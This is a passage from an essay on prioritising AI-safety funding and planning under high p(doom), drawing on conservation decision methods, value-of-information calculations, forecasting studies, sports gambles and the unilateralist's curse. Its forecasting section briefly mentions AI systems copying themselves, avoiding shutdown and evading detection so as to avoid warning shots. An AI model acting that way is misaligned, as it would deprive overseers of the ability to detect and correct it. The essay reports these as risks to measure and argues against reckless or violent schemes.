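| No direct action | 90 | 2 (2%) | 33 (37%) |

Direct action meant addressing a threat or managing the animals, for example by breeding them in captivity. Legal protection alone was not associated with recovery. Where direct action worked, it took a median of 18 years to bring the population back to 100.

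People did not choose these species at random. They may have chosen animals that were easier to find or threats that were easier to control, and some of the neglected species may have been beyond saving, or already gone, before anyone could act. The gap therefore probably overstates the effect of conservation. But a 61% recovery rate makes it hard to argue that tiny populations are generally hopeless.

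Smith and colleagues present their findings as evidence against abandoning such species. The findings are consistent with the protocol's formula, which can rank these species highly. If a critically endangered species has a possible gain of 0.90 and a 61% chance of success, its expected gain is 0.55. A project for a vulnerable species with a possible gain of 0.05 would have to cost less than a tenth as much to rank higher, even if it were certain to work. The findings are evidence against entering a chance of success near zero because a population is small. The study did not compare costs, so it cannot show whether the same money would have saved more species elsewhere.

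### Applying the protocol to AI risk

A conservation agency can lose one species and still save another. AI funders have only humanity to save, so they can only stop funding particular projects or stop preparing for futures in which nothing they do would help.

The gains from saving different species can also be added together, because saving the orchid is worth the same whether or not the frog survives. The value of a project to prevent AI catastrophe often depends on which others go ahead, because some projects protect against separate dangers and others are alternative ways of averting the same one. Suppose a funder can afford two of three equally expensive projects. Two are similar treaty campaigns that would add 1.0 and 0.9 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival if each ran alone, but only 1.2 together. The third is a technical project that would add 0.5 points whatever else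 happened. If the funder ranks the projects once and takes the top two, it chooses both campaigns and gains 1.2 points. If it chooses the better campaign and then scores the others again, the second campaign would add only 0.2 points, so it chooses the technical project and gains 1.5 points in total.

The New South Wales method already does something like this for costs. When two projects need the same action at the same place, such as poisoning foxes, the method splits the cost between them. The computer program can drop the lowest-ranked project, recalculate the shared costs and rank the rest again. AI funders could do the same with overlapping benefits, though they would have to estimate the overlaps.

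People who rank AI projects by their effect on humanity's survival should not mark projects down for being risky. An agency that manages hundreds of species might sensibly accept a slightly lower expected number of survivors in return for a more predictable number. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, no such trade is available, and even a very cautious person should choose whatever gives the highest overall chance of survival. Requiring a minimum chance of success would be even worse, because someone with a high p(doom) may think every available project will probably fail, and would end up funding nothing.

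The protocol's way of breaking down success is more useful. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of getting a law passed, the law has a 50% chance of slowing AI development, and slower development would add two percentage points to the chance of survival. The campaign would then add an expected 0.2 points. The funder can find out within a few years whether the law has passed, and later whether development has slowed. Conservationists can also eventually count the emus, but nobody can observe a two-point change in humanity's chance of survival. An AI organisation that reports only papers published or meetings held leaves out whether its work had any effect, as a wildlife programme does if it never checks the population.

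Conservationists can also learn from one project how to run the next, because many species need the same few kinds of action. Predator Free NZ's *If you've ever thought, "what's the point?" about nature conservation* describes research in which more recent projects tended to do better, though many projects had left wildlife worse off than doing nothing would have. Some AI work repeats too, such as training courses or attempts to pass safety laws. But humanity has not yet faced AI more powerful than itself, and it may not get a second attempt at surviving it.

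This lack of experience limits how finely AI projects can be ranked. In New South Wales, the scores followed costs closely, and costs are easier to estimate than benefits. For AI projects, the benefits are the main uncertainty. Published estimates of one added researcher's effect differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so an exact ranking of 50 AI projects would mostly reflect who made the estimates. Sorting projects into a few broad bands is more realistic, and the scores must allow negative values because AI projects can increase the danger.

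Any ranking also leaves out projects that nobody has written down. The plains rat, a native Australian rodent, was on the state's list of extinct species until officials reclassified it as vulnerable in 2021. It belonged to a high-priority group but got no money in the 2021–26 budget because nobody had finished the plan the programme requires. A promising new approach to AI safety could also go unfunded if funders consider only detailed proposals from established organisations.

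Funders can set money aside for emergencies, but they have to protect it from other uses. The New South Wales programme had an emergency fund of $250,000 a year. In the three financial years from mid-2019, which included catastrophic bushfires, officials spent none of it on emergencies. They used it to cover planned projects, because they had promised more money than they had.

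## When learning more is worth more than acting

Estimates of what an AI project would achieve are so rough that a funder might want better ones before choosing. But getting better estimates takes money and time that could go to the projects. Decision theorists weigh this tradeoff by calculating the value of information, which is how much they expect learning something first to improve a decision. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the method in 1966.

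### What an answer is worth

Suppose the researcher in the two-world example, who has 80% credence in the hard world, can work on only one of two projects. A broad project would add 0.1 to the log odds of survival in either world. A specialised project, designed for the most severe problems, would add 0.5 in the hard world and nothing in the easier one. The table shows the gains in percentage points of survival.

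| Project | Gain in the hard world | Gain in the easier world | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.206 | 2.498 | 0.664 |
| Specialised | 1.255 | 0 | 1.004 |

A researcher who has to act now should choose the specialised project. If they could first learn for certain which world they are in, they would choose the specialised project in the hard world and the broad one in the easier world. Their expected gain would be 0.8 × 1.255 + 0.2 × 2.498, or 1.50 points. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.50 points. This whole gain comes from the easier world, where the specialised project would have been wasted.

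In general, if G(a, w) is the gain from action a in world w,

value of perfect information = Σ P(w) × maxₐ G(a, w) − maxₐ Σ P(w) × G(a, w),

where maxₐ means taking the best available action. Before the minus sign, the researcher picks the best action separately for each world. After it, they have to pick one action for all of them.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study identifies the right world 80% of the time, whichever world that is. It will point to the easier world with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, and half of those results will be wrong. A researcher who gets this result should therefore give each world a 50% chance and switch to the broad project, which now has an expected gain of 1.352 points against 0.628 for the specialised one. If the study points to the hard world, their credence in that world rises to 94% and they keep the specialised project, with an expected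 gain of 1.181. Averaging over the two results gives

0.32 × 1.352 + 0.68 × 1.181 = 1.236,

so the study is worth about 0.23 points, a little under half as much as certainty.

A less accurate study can be worth nothing. The researcher should switch to the broad project only if their credence in the easier world reaches about 30%. A study that is right 60% of the time could raise that credence from 20% to 27% at most, so they would choose the specialised project whatever the result. In this example, a study has to be right more than about 63% of the time to have any value.

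Information has no value for a decision if no possible result would change the choice. Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015) write in *When do we need more data* that ecologists often ignore this rule, calling for further research on the assumption that more information will lead to better decisions. It is easy to make the same assumption about AI. If one project were better than the other in both worlds, finding out which world is real would not help anyone choose between the projects, even though it might move their p(doom) by tens of percentage points.

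Information is worth most when the choice is close. With 30% credence in the easier world, the two projects are almost equally good, and knowing for certain which world we are in would be worth 0.73 points. With 5% credence it would be worth about 0.12 points, and with 1% only 0.025. But the calculation uses a person's own credences, so a pessimist who is wrongly sure of the hard world will also conclude that there is little point in checking. A partial safeguard is to ask what the study would be worth to a well-informed colleague who is less sure.

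### What waiting costs

These values don't account for the effort the study takes. If that effort is taken from the projects, and their gains shrink in proportion, the 80%-accurate study is worth doing only if it takes less than about 19% of the effort available for the projects. Even a perfectly accurate study would be worth no more than a third of that effort.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will arrive before the study ends, too late for either project to help. The expected gain from studying first falls to 0.8 × 1.236, or 0.989 points, slightly less than the 1.004 from acting at once. A researcher who can start the specialised project straight away, and drop it if the study points to the easier world, loses much less by commissioning the study. Some projects also produce information as they go. In the first few months of meetings, treaty campaigners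 will learn how officials respond, which they could only guess from a desk study.

Waiting is easier to justify when an action can't be undone. Conservationists face this choice when a species has only one declining population left and they could catch every remaining animal for captive breeding. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which managers put off a critical action while they gather information. Animals do better in the wild than in captivity, which favours waiting, but the population may die out in the meantime. According to the paper, much of the failure to act in time comes from a lack of planning. If managers decide in advance which population size will trigger the capture, they can wait without putting it off indefinitely.

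### Koalas and tigers

Conservationists have calculated the value of information for real decisions. In *How much is new information worth?*, Maxwell, Rhodes and colleagues (2015) studied a declining koala population whose managers were unsure how well the animals survived and bred, and how habitat cover affected the threats that killed them. For each hypothesis, the researchers calculated the best way to divide the budget and how fast the population would then grow. They found that managers should spend no more than 1.7% of their budget on answering these questions.

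The managers had a lot to learn about koalas, but very little of it would have changed what they did. Some actions were so much more cost-efficient than others that they remained the best choice under almost every hypothesis. When the researchers made the actions similarly cost-efficient, the value of information rose up to fortyfold.

Actual plans for threatened species put far more into learning. *Optimal Learning and Management of Threatened Species* cites a 2020 study by Buxton and colleagues in which, according to its title, half of the resources in such plans go to research and monitoring. Results from one koala population can't show that this is too much, and as Possingham (2014) points out, monitoring has many purposes besides improving decisions. The New South Wales auditors, for example, needed population counts to find out whether the state's programme was working. But a planner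 who justifies the spending as a way to improve decisions should be able to name a decision that the research or monitoring might change.

The decision is harder when a species may already be gone. Managers may keep protecting a place where no animals are left, or give up while some survive. In *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species*, Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2008) looked for the best policy with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions when nobody can observe the true state directly. Each year the managers can protect the site, survey it or spend the money elsewhere. The best policy usually goes through these in order. Managers first protect the species without checking that it is there. As years pass without a sighting, their belief that it survives falls until a survey becomes worthwhile. If surveys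 lower that belief enough, they leave the site and spend the money elsewhere.

The case study used the Sumatran tiger. *Should I Spread My Risk or Concentrate My Efforts*, a related paper by McDonald-Madden, Chades and colleagues, puts the yearly chance of a local population dying out at 5.8% if managers protect it and 10% if they don't. A survey has a 78.2% chance of detecting tigers that are present. Without a survey, the chance is 0.1%, so ten years of protecting the site without seeing a tiger is almost no evidence that the tigers have gone. Someone who began certain that tigers were there should still think it about 55% likely, and nearly all of that drop comes from the yearly risk of extinction. If managers then spent a year surveying instead of protecting and found no tiger, the probability would fall to about 18%. A second such year would reduce it to 4%.

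The team was surprised by how long managers should keep protecting a species they haven't seen. Possingham said Australians should have protected the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, for at least another 20 years before giving up (University of Queensland, 2008). But Chadès's rule of thumb is that managers who can't find a species at a site after seven or more years should probably abandon it. The right period depends on how valuable the species is, how easy it is to find and how quickly it is likely to die out, so the seven-year figure shouldn't be applied to other problems.

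The reasoning does apply to a pessimist who wonders whether it is already too late for a particular route to survival. Suppose a treaty campaign would add 2 percentage points to the chance of survival if governments are still open to a treaty, and nothing if they aren't. The best alternative would add 0.3 points either way. The campaign is the better choice if the chance that governments are open is above 15%. A campaigner who puts it at 60% has little reason to investigate further, since few studies could bring it below 15%. At 20%, a few months of careful inquiry might be well worth the delay.

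Campaigners have an advantage over tiger managers because they also learn from campaigning. Anti-poaching patrols rarely see a tiger, but people who spend a year lobbying ministers usually notice whether anyone is listening.

### Questions that would move forecasts

Some events would be evidence about humanity's chance of surviving AI, though nobody can measure that chance as directly as they can survey a tiger reserve. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to identify such events.

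For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", who have records of unusually accurate prediction. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot. The events had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions with clear conditions for a yes or no answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what probability of extinction they would give if it happened and if it did not.

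The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty if the two kinds were equally informative. For questions due to be settled between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

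Answering even the best questions would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The researchers scored each question by how much people would learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing whether AI will cause extinction. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectually scored 6.3%. One about AI systems taking over administrative powers, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, scored 3.6%. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

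These scores depend on eight people's quick guesses about remote events. All eight were fairly sceptical about extinction from AI, and more worried experts seemed to find different questions informative, particularly whether developers had aligned advanced systems. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that the most discussed questions about AI are the most useful to track.

The Forecasting Research Institute's other project tried to find out what would bring worried and sceptical people closer together. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people from each side, who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The typical worried participant put in 31 hours and the typical sceptic 80. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and ended at 0.12%. The worried group, all experts in the field, went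 from 25% to 20%, though many participants said something other than the project's arguments had moved them.

Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also didn't expect events before 2030 to resolve much of the disagreement. One of the best questions they found would close the gap by about 5% in expectation, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. It would be strange if they had found a much better one, because someone whose estimate is 0.12% and who says that an event would raise it to 5% must think the event is at most 2.4% likely. Otherwise, their estimate would already be higher.

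One of the strongest questions was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if none had occurred by 2030. Otherwise the two groups mostly wanted to know different things, so an investigation that settled one group's doubts might not settle the other's.

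Both projects measured how much an answer would be expected to change people's beliefs, rather than how much it would improve their decisions. Suppose exactly one of two safety techniques works, each is equally likely to be the one, and a funder can afford to develop only one. A test that identified the right technique would double the funder's expected gain. Yet either result would leave the funder with the same p(doom), so the test would score zero on the institute's measure.

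A large change in belief can also leave a decision unchanged. Suppose the superforecasters persuade the researcher choosing between the broad and specialised projects to give the sceptics a 50% chance of being right. The researcher's p(doom) falls from 88.4% to about 44%. If the sceptics are right, the risk is only 0.12% and neither project can do much good, so the expected gain from each roughly halves. The specialised project is still better, at about 0.50 points to 0.34. The change would matter if the researcher were choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics.

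Even the direction of a change in p(doom) may be a poor guide to what to do. In the conditional-trees study, some experts' answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely if there was a warning shot, a smaller incident that reveals the danger. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because a warning shot might also frighten governments into acting. The reader added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding warning shots. Frightened governments are easier to persuade, so a warning shot could make a treaty campaign much more valuable even if p(doom) rose.

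### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A finding published in November 2026 changed many forecasts at once. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help explained perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

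The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Progress may also be slower on messier tasks that are hard to grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and saw no bottleneck that would hold progress back. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that rival developers wouldn't see it. Readers who trust METR's judgement still get much of the benefit of that evidence, while for other readers the finding is like the result of a less accurate study.

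Forecasters who did trust METR's assessment changed their minds a good deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecasters now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI researchers will be so good that a company would rather keep them than the best human team. They name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

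The value of learning more depends on who is deciding. The discussion of arrival dates used three invented plans: starting research now, taking a doctorate first and founding an organisation. Someone who gave probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% to AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045 should already have chosen to start research. If METR's finding moves those probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected gain from starting now rises from 8.2 to 9.0 microdooms and the other plans fall far behind. This person's plan therefore stays the same, even though the finding has greatly changed their view of the future.

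Learning more could be very valuable for somebody who expected AI to come late. With credences of 10%, 40% and 50%, their best plan is to found the organisation, which has an expected gain of 11.8 microdooms, compared with 7.2 for starting research. Moving to the new credences cuts the organisation's expected gain to 2.3, so switching to research is worth an extra 6.7. A public assessment can help every such person, so it seems well worth 11 weeks of a small team's time.

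Some decisions depend on how fast AI research is progressing. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as observing or expecting progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A more precise measurement could have changed the answer, since progress 1.4 times as fast would fall short of the threshold and progress 2.5 times as fast would pass it. That measurement would now matter much less to the decision, because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

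The same evidence may matter for one of a company's decisions but not another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, which gives no reason to withdraw them. But the reviewers thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which affects how soon it needs stronger precautions.

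The most important decision for governments is whether to slow development. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A minister who had thought this premature might reconsider, but one who opposes any pause because rival countries would ignore it has no reason to, since METR didn't study what rivals would do. Evidence on whether inspectors could detect a secret training run would help the second minister more, even if it barely changed anyone's forecast of when AI will arrive.

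The researcher with the two projects also learns little from the finding about which world is real, because fast progress leaves less time to solve the alignment problem but doesn't show how hard the problem is. The finding does change how long they can justify spending on finding out. The 80%-accurate study was worth at most 19% of the effort available. If a project's benefit is proportional to the time left before advanced AI, a researcher who expects ten years could spend nearly two of them on the study. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A researcher who believed that would need the answer in less than ten weeks.

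## Long shots and the harm they can do

People who think they have only months left may abandon careful work for a long shot, an action whose outcomes vary widely and which they choose for its small chance of a very good result. Losing sports teams do this in the last minutes of a game, and they are sometimes right to. Whether a pessimist about AI should do the same depends largely on how much harm a failed gamble would do.

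### When a wider spread helps

Suppose a plan succeeds only if its result passes a threshold, and the expected result is two units short. If results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the plan succeeds 2.3% of the time. Another plan with the same expected result but a standard deviation of 2 succeeds 15.9% of the time, because the threshold is one standard deviation away instead of two. The second plan's failures fall further below the threshold on average, but that doesn't matter if every result below it is equally bad.

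A riskier plan usually also lowers the expected result, and the advantage disappears if it lowers it by two units.

| Plan | Expected shortfall | Spread | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Risky, at no cost | 2 | 2 | 15.9% |
| Risky, costing one unit | 3 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Risky, costing two units | 4 | 2 | 2.3% |

The chance of success depends on the shortfall divided by the spread of possible outcomes. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) uses this ratio to work out when a weaker team should gamble, and finds that the team's best strategy for winning sometimes makes it lose by more on average. In one example, an American football team can choose a run that gains 3 yards 90% of the time or a long pass that gains 50 yards 2% of the time. The run gains more on average, but a team that needs 40 yards from its last play can win only with the pass.

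A team that is ahead should avoid gambles. If the expected result is two units above the threshold, doubling the spread cuts the chance of success from 97.7% to 84.1%. A team with a long game left also has less reason to gamble. When four times as many plays remain, a difference in average gain adds up to four times as much, but the spread only doubles, so Skinner advises such a team to choose whatever does best on average. By the same reasoning, someone who expects many opportunities to improve humanity's odds before AI arrives should be less willing to gamble than someone who expects only one.

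### Birds, hockey teams and failing banks

A small bird in winter has to eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Biologists' energy budget rule predicts that it will choose a steady source of food if that would provide enough, and a variable source if it wouldn't. An early experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, small American songbirds, supported the rule. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes how the birds chose between two feeders with the same average number of seeds. They preferred the constant feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were running short.

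Later experiments mostly failed to find this switch. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice short of food or water became more cautious. Some of the tests may have poorly imitated the conditions in which the animals evolved. The rule is still a good account of how a bird could maximise its chance of surviving the night, but the evidence that animals in general follow it is weak.

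Houston and Rosenström also reject the broader idea that anyone who is badly off should take risks. Low reserves justify a gamble only when the safe option would leave the animal below the level it needs. A junco that gambles and loses starves, but its gamble doesn't cause other juncos to starve.

Ice hockey provides better evidence, because the odds are known. A team that is a goal down near the end can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used a season of National Hockey League results to estimate the effect. The team's chance of scoring in any ten seconds rises from 0.65% to 1.97%, while its opponent's rises from 0.65% to 4.30%. Over a full minute, the team's chance of scoring rises from about 4% to 11%, and its opponent's from about 4% to 23%.

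The team will therefore concede more goals than it gains, on average. But losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, and the goalkeeper can return if the team draws level. Asness and Brown calculate that a team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left. Coaches had known the tactic since 1931 but usually waited until about the last minute. Even if the extra attacker scored a quarter less often than estimated, the team should make the change about four minutes from the end.

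Coaches now pull the goalkeeper earlier and succeed more often, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*. Most attempts still fail. Bleedin' Blue's *Have the St. Louis Blues improved their Achilles Heel from last season?* counts 1,002 attempts in the 2024–25 season, in which the teams without a goalkeeper scored 218 goals and conceded 524. They conceded 2.4 goals for each one they scored, close to the 2.2 in the earlier estimate.

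Hockey shows that a gamble can be right even if it usually fails, and that experts can be too cautious for decades. But a coach has records of thousands of minutes of play and another match within days, and people planning for advanced AI have neither.

The owners of a failing bank have a less respectable reason to gamble, which is that others bear the losses. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the deposit insurer loses $5 million. The owners could instead make an investment with a 10% chance of gaining $20 million and a 90% chance of losing $30 million. The investment loses $25 million on average, but the owners keep $15 million if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. The insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $31.5 million.

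Economists call this gambling for resurrection. In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations kept operating after they had become insolvent, some of them making risky loans with insured deposits, and taxpayers eventually paid most of the cost. Political scientists use the same term for leaders who prolong a losing war because they would lose their position if defeated, while soldiers and civilians suffer the harm of continued fighting. Such motives are hard to prove, since a leader may sincerely think the war can still be won.

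The bank example shows that a gamble can be good for the people who choose it and bad overall. An AI company that is losing to its rivals could be in the same position as the bank's owners if its only hope is to release a system before testing it properly. The company would collect most of the profit if the system worked, but everyone would share the harm if it failed. A despairing campaigner has a different incentive, because they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But they would still be gambling with the lives of people who may think they have a good chance of surviving.

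### What a pessimist still has to lose

Even if p(doom) is 90%, a long shot that backfires could destroy the remaining 10% chance of survival, which is worth about 820 million lives in expectation. People who say "we're doomed anyway, so we may as well try it" are treating that chance as zero.

Suppose a drastic plan has a 1% chance of raising the chance of survival to 60% and a 10% chance of backfiring and reducing it to zero. For someone who thinks the chance of survival is 10% without the plan, the chance of success adds 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 percentage points, and the chance of backfiring subtracts 0.10 × 10, or 1 point, so the plan does more harm than good. For someone who starts at 0.1%, the plan adds 0.6 points and subtracts only 0.01. The possible loss is small enough to ignore only when the starting chance is near zero, as it is here. The two effects balance at a starting chance of about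 5.5%, so people with a p(doom) of 90% and 95% would reach opposite conclusions, although nobody can estimate p(doom) that precisely.

Uncertainty about how hard the problem is makes gambling even less attractive. Suppose that in the two-world example survival depends on passing a threshold, as in the table, and a bold plan doubles the spread but lowers the expected result by one unit. The plan would raise the chance of survival from 2% to 6.3% in the hard world but cut it from 50% to 31% in the easier one. The overall chance would fall slightly, from 11.6% to 11.2%, because most of it comes from the easier world, even though the researcher thinks that world is unlikely.

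The word "risk" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. *The two faces of risk* distinguishes a spread of outcomes from a possibility of harm. A losing team wants a spread that includes winning, but a desperate scheme may add new ways to fail without adding any way to succeed.

Yudkowsky thinks most desperate schemes would make things worse. He notes that when engineers have misunderstood something basic about a rocket, it usually explodes earlier than expected and seldom flies better. He also warns that such schemes take people and money away from work that could exploit unexpected good luck. They can also harm the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. Public hysteria makes everyone who takes the danger seriously look foolish, and if well-meaning people lie for the cause, others can no longer rely on what they say.

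Yudkowsky uses the analogy of someone who proposes robbing a bank to help the poor, and who counts the money the poor would receive but leaves out the chance of being caught and the damage to trust. He doesn't tally how past schemes turned out, so his argument can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but he does identify downsides that a hopeful planner is likely to omit.

Ladish, who encourages people to look for outs, agrees with Yudkowsky about unethical plans and expects violence to be counterproductive. An attack on an AI laboratory, for instance, might delay one company, but it would discredit everyone campaigning for a treaty. Ladish was frustrated at having to spell this out. One commenter thought he should worry more, because a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless readers could do more harm than many sensible readers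 do good. Someone replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Even so, the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

### When any one group can act alone

A plan can go ahead even if almost everyone who considers it sees that it is harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine cases where each of several well-meaning groups could take an action without the others. The group with the most inflated view of the action then decides for all of them. If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

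1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%.

With twenty groups it is 64%. None of them needs to be selfish or biased for this to happen.

Despair could make the problem much worse. If the belief that humanity is doomed anyway raised each group's chance of error from 5% to 15%, the chance that at least one of ten groups would err would be 80%, assuming their errors were independent. Groups that read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the chance down towards that for a single group but also makes agreement among them less reassuring.

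In 1859 many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Mistakes like this are especially harmful because nobody can reverse them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups share their evidence before acting, each demand a wider margin of benefit when many others could do the same thing, or put the decision to a vote. If at least six of the ten groups had to approve, the chance of their approving the harmful act would be about three in a million, though shared errors would make it higher in practice. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed it after agreeing on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year.

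Too much deference can also do harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have often done great good, as Harriet Tubman did when she helped enslaved Americans escape, and that pressure to conform is already strong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle, although people may remember the rebels who succeeded better than those who failed. Some commenters replied that history is a poor guide to technologies whose effects are global and permanent.

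The curse can also block good actions. Suppose a treaty needs ten governments to sign, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a good treaty to be harmful. There is then a 40% chance that at least one refuses and the treaty fails.

Caution is more likely to prevent a good plan from being carried out when fewer groups are able to do it. If ten groups are able, and caution reduces each one's chance of going ahead to an independent 50%, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will. If only one group is able, the same caution prevents the plan half the time. A group with a rare opportunity therefore has more reason to act on its own judgement, but it should first find out whether others had the same opportunity and turned it down.

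### When a long shot is defensible

A long shot is much easier to justify if people can reverse it. A funder can support an unusual project for a year under a stopping rule, which is a condition set in advance for ending or changing the project. Nobody can withdraw a dangerous technique after publishing it, so a plan that depends on publishing one needs much stronger evidence beforehand.

Other people should also review the plan and be able to stop it. Some of them should have a lower p(doom) than its supporters, because fellow pessimists may overlook the same chances of survival as the supporters. If reviewers independently stopped four out of five harmful plans, each group's 5% chance of wrongly going ahead would fall to 1%, and the chance that at least one of ten groups went ahead would fall from 40% to just under 10%.

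The harm from a failed long shot should fall mainly on people who have agreed to bear it. A strange research idea usually meets this condition, since the funder loses some money and the researchers lose some time. A worldwide pause in AI development doesn't, because it would burden almost everyone. A pause could still be justified, but governments that answer to the people affected should make that decision, and a worried group shouldn't try to force one by sabotage.

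Funders can back many long shots when failures cost little. If fifty independent research ideas each have a 2% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. By the same calculation, there is a 64% chance of ruining humanity's remaining prospects if fifty independent schemes each carry a 2% risk of doing so.

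## How hopelessness and overoptimism distort planning

Someone can correctly calculate the value of long shots and still choose badly, because they are too discouraged to start a useful project or too attached to a useless one. Psychologists have studied both errors for decades, but hardly ever in people who expect humanity to die out. Their evidence on hopelessness comes mostly from studies of laboratory animals, charity appeals and messages about climate change, and their evidence on overoptimism comes mostly from studies of ordinary deadlines and forecasts. How far these findings apply to someone choosing between AI projects is partly guesswork.

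### Learned helplessness

The idea that animals can learn to be helpless comes from experiments on dogs. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in one group received 64 electric shocks while strapped in a harness and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. A "yoked" group received shocks of the same length but could do nothing to stop them. The third group received none. A day later, each dog had ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier.

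| Earlier experience | Average failures in ten trials | Dogs that failed at least nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| The same shocks without control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The dogs with and without control had received the same shocks, so pain alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs without control had learned that nothing they did would help, and then applied this lesson in a situation where it was false.

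In another experiment, dogs that had already learned to jump the barrier did not become passive after a session of inescapable shocks. Dogs whose first shocks at the barrier were also inescapable did become passive, so the protection came from having had control there rather than from knowing the place. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, found that passive dogs improved when the experimenters repeatedly forced them to make the movement that ended the shock. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) saw a similar pattern in people, who did worse on later tasks they could have completed after facing a noise they couldn't stop or problems with no solution.

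In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. They now think that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged distress, and that what animals learn is control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) bases this on experiments with rats. Long series of shocks activate serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which makes a rat passive and fearful. If the rat can end the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. Activating the cells with drugs makes a rat passive even without shocks, so the passivity doesn't depend on learning anything about shocks.

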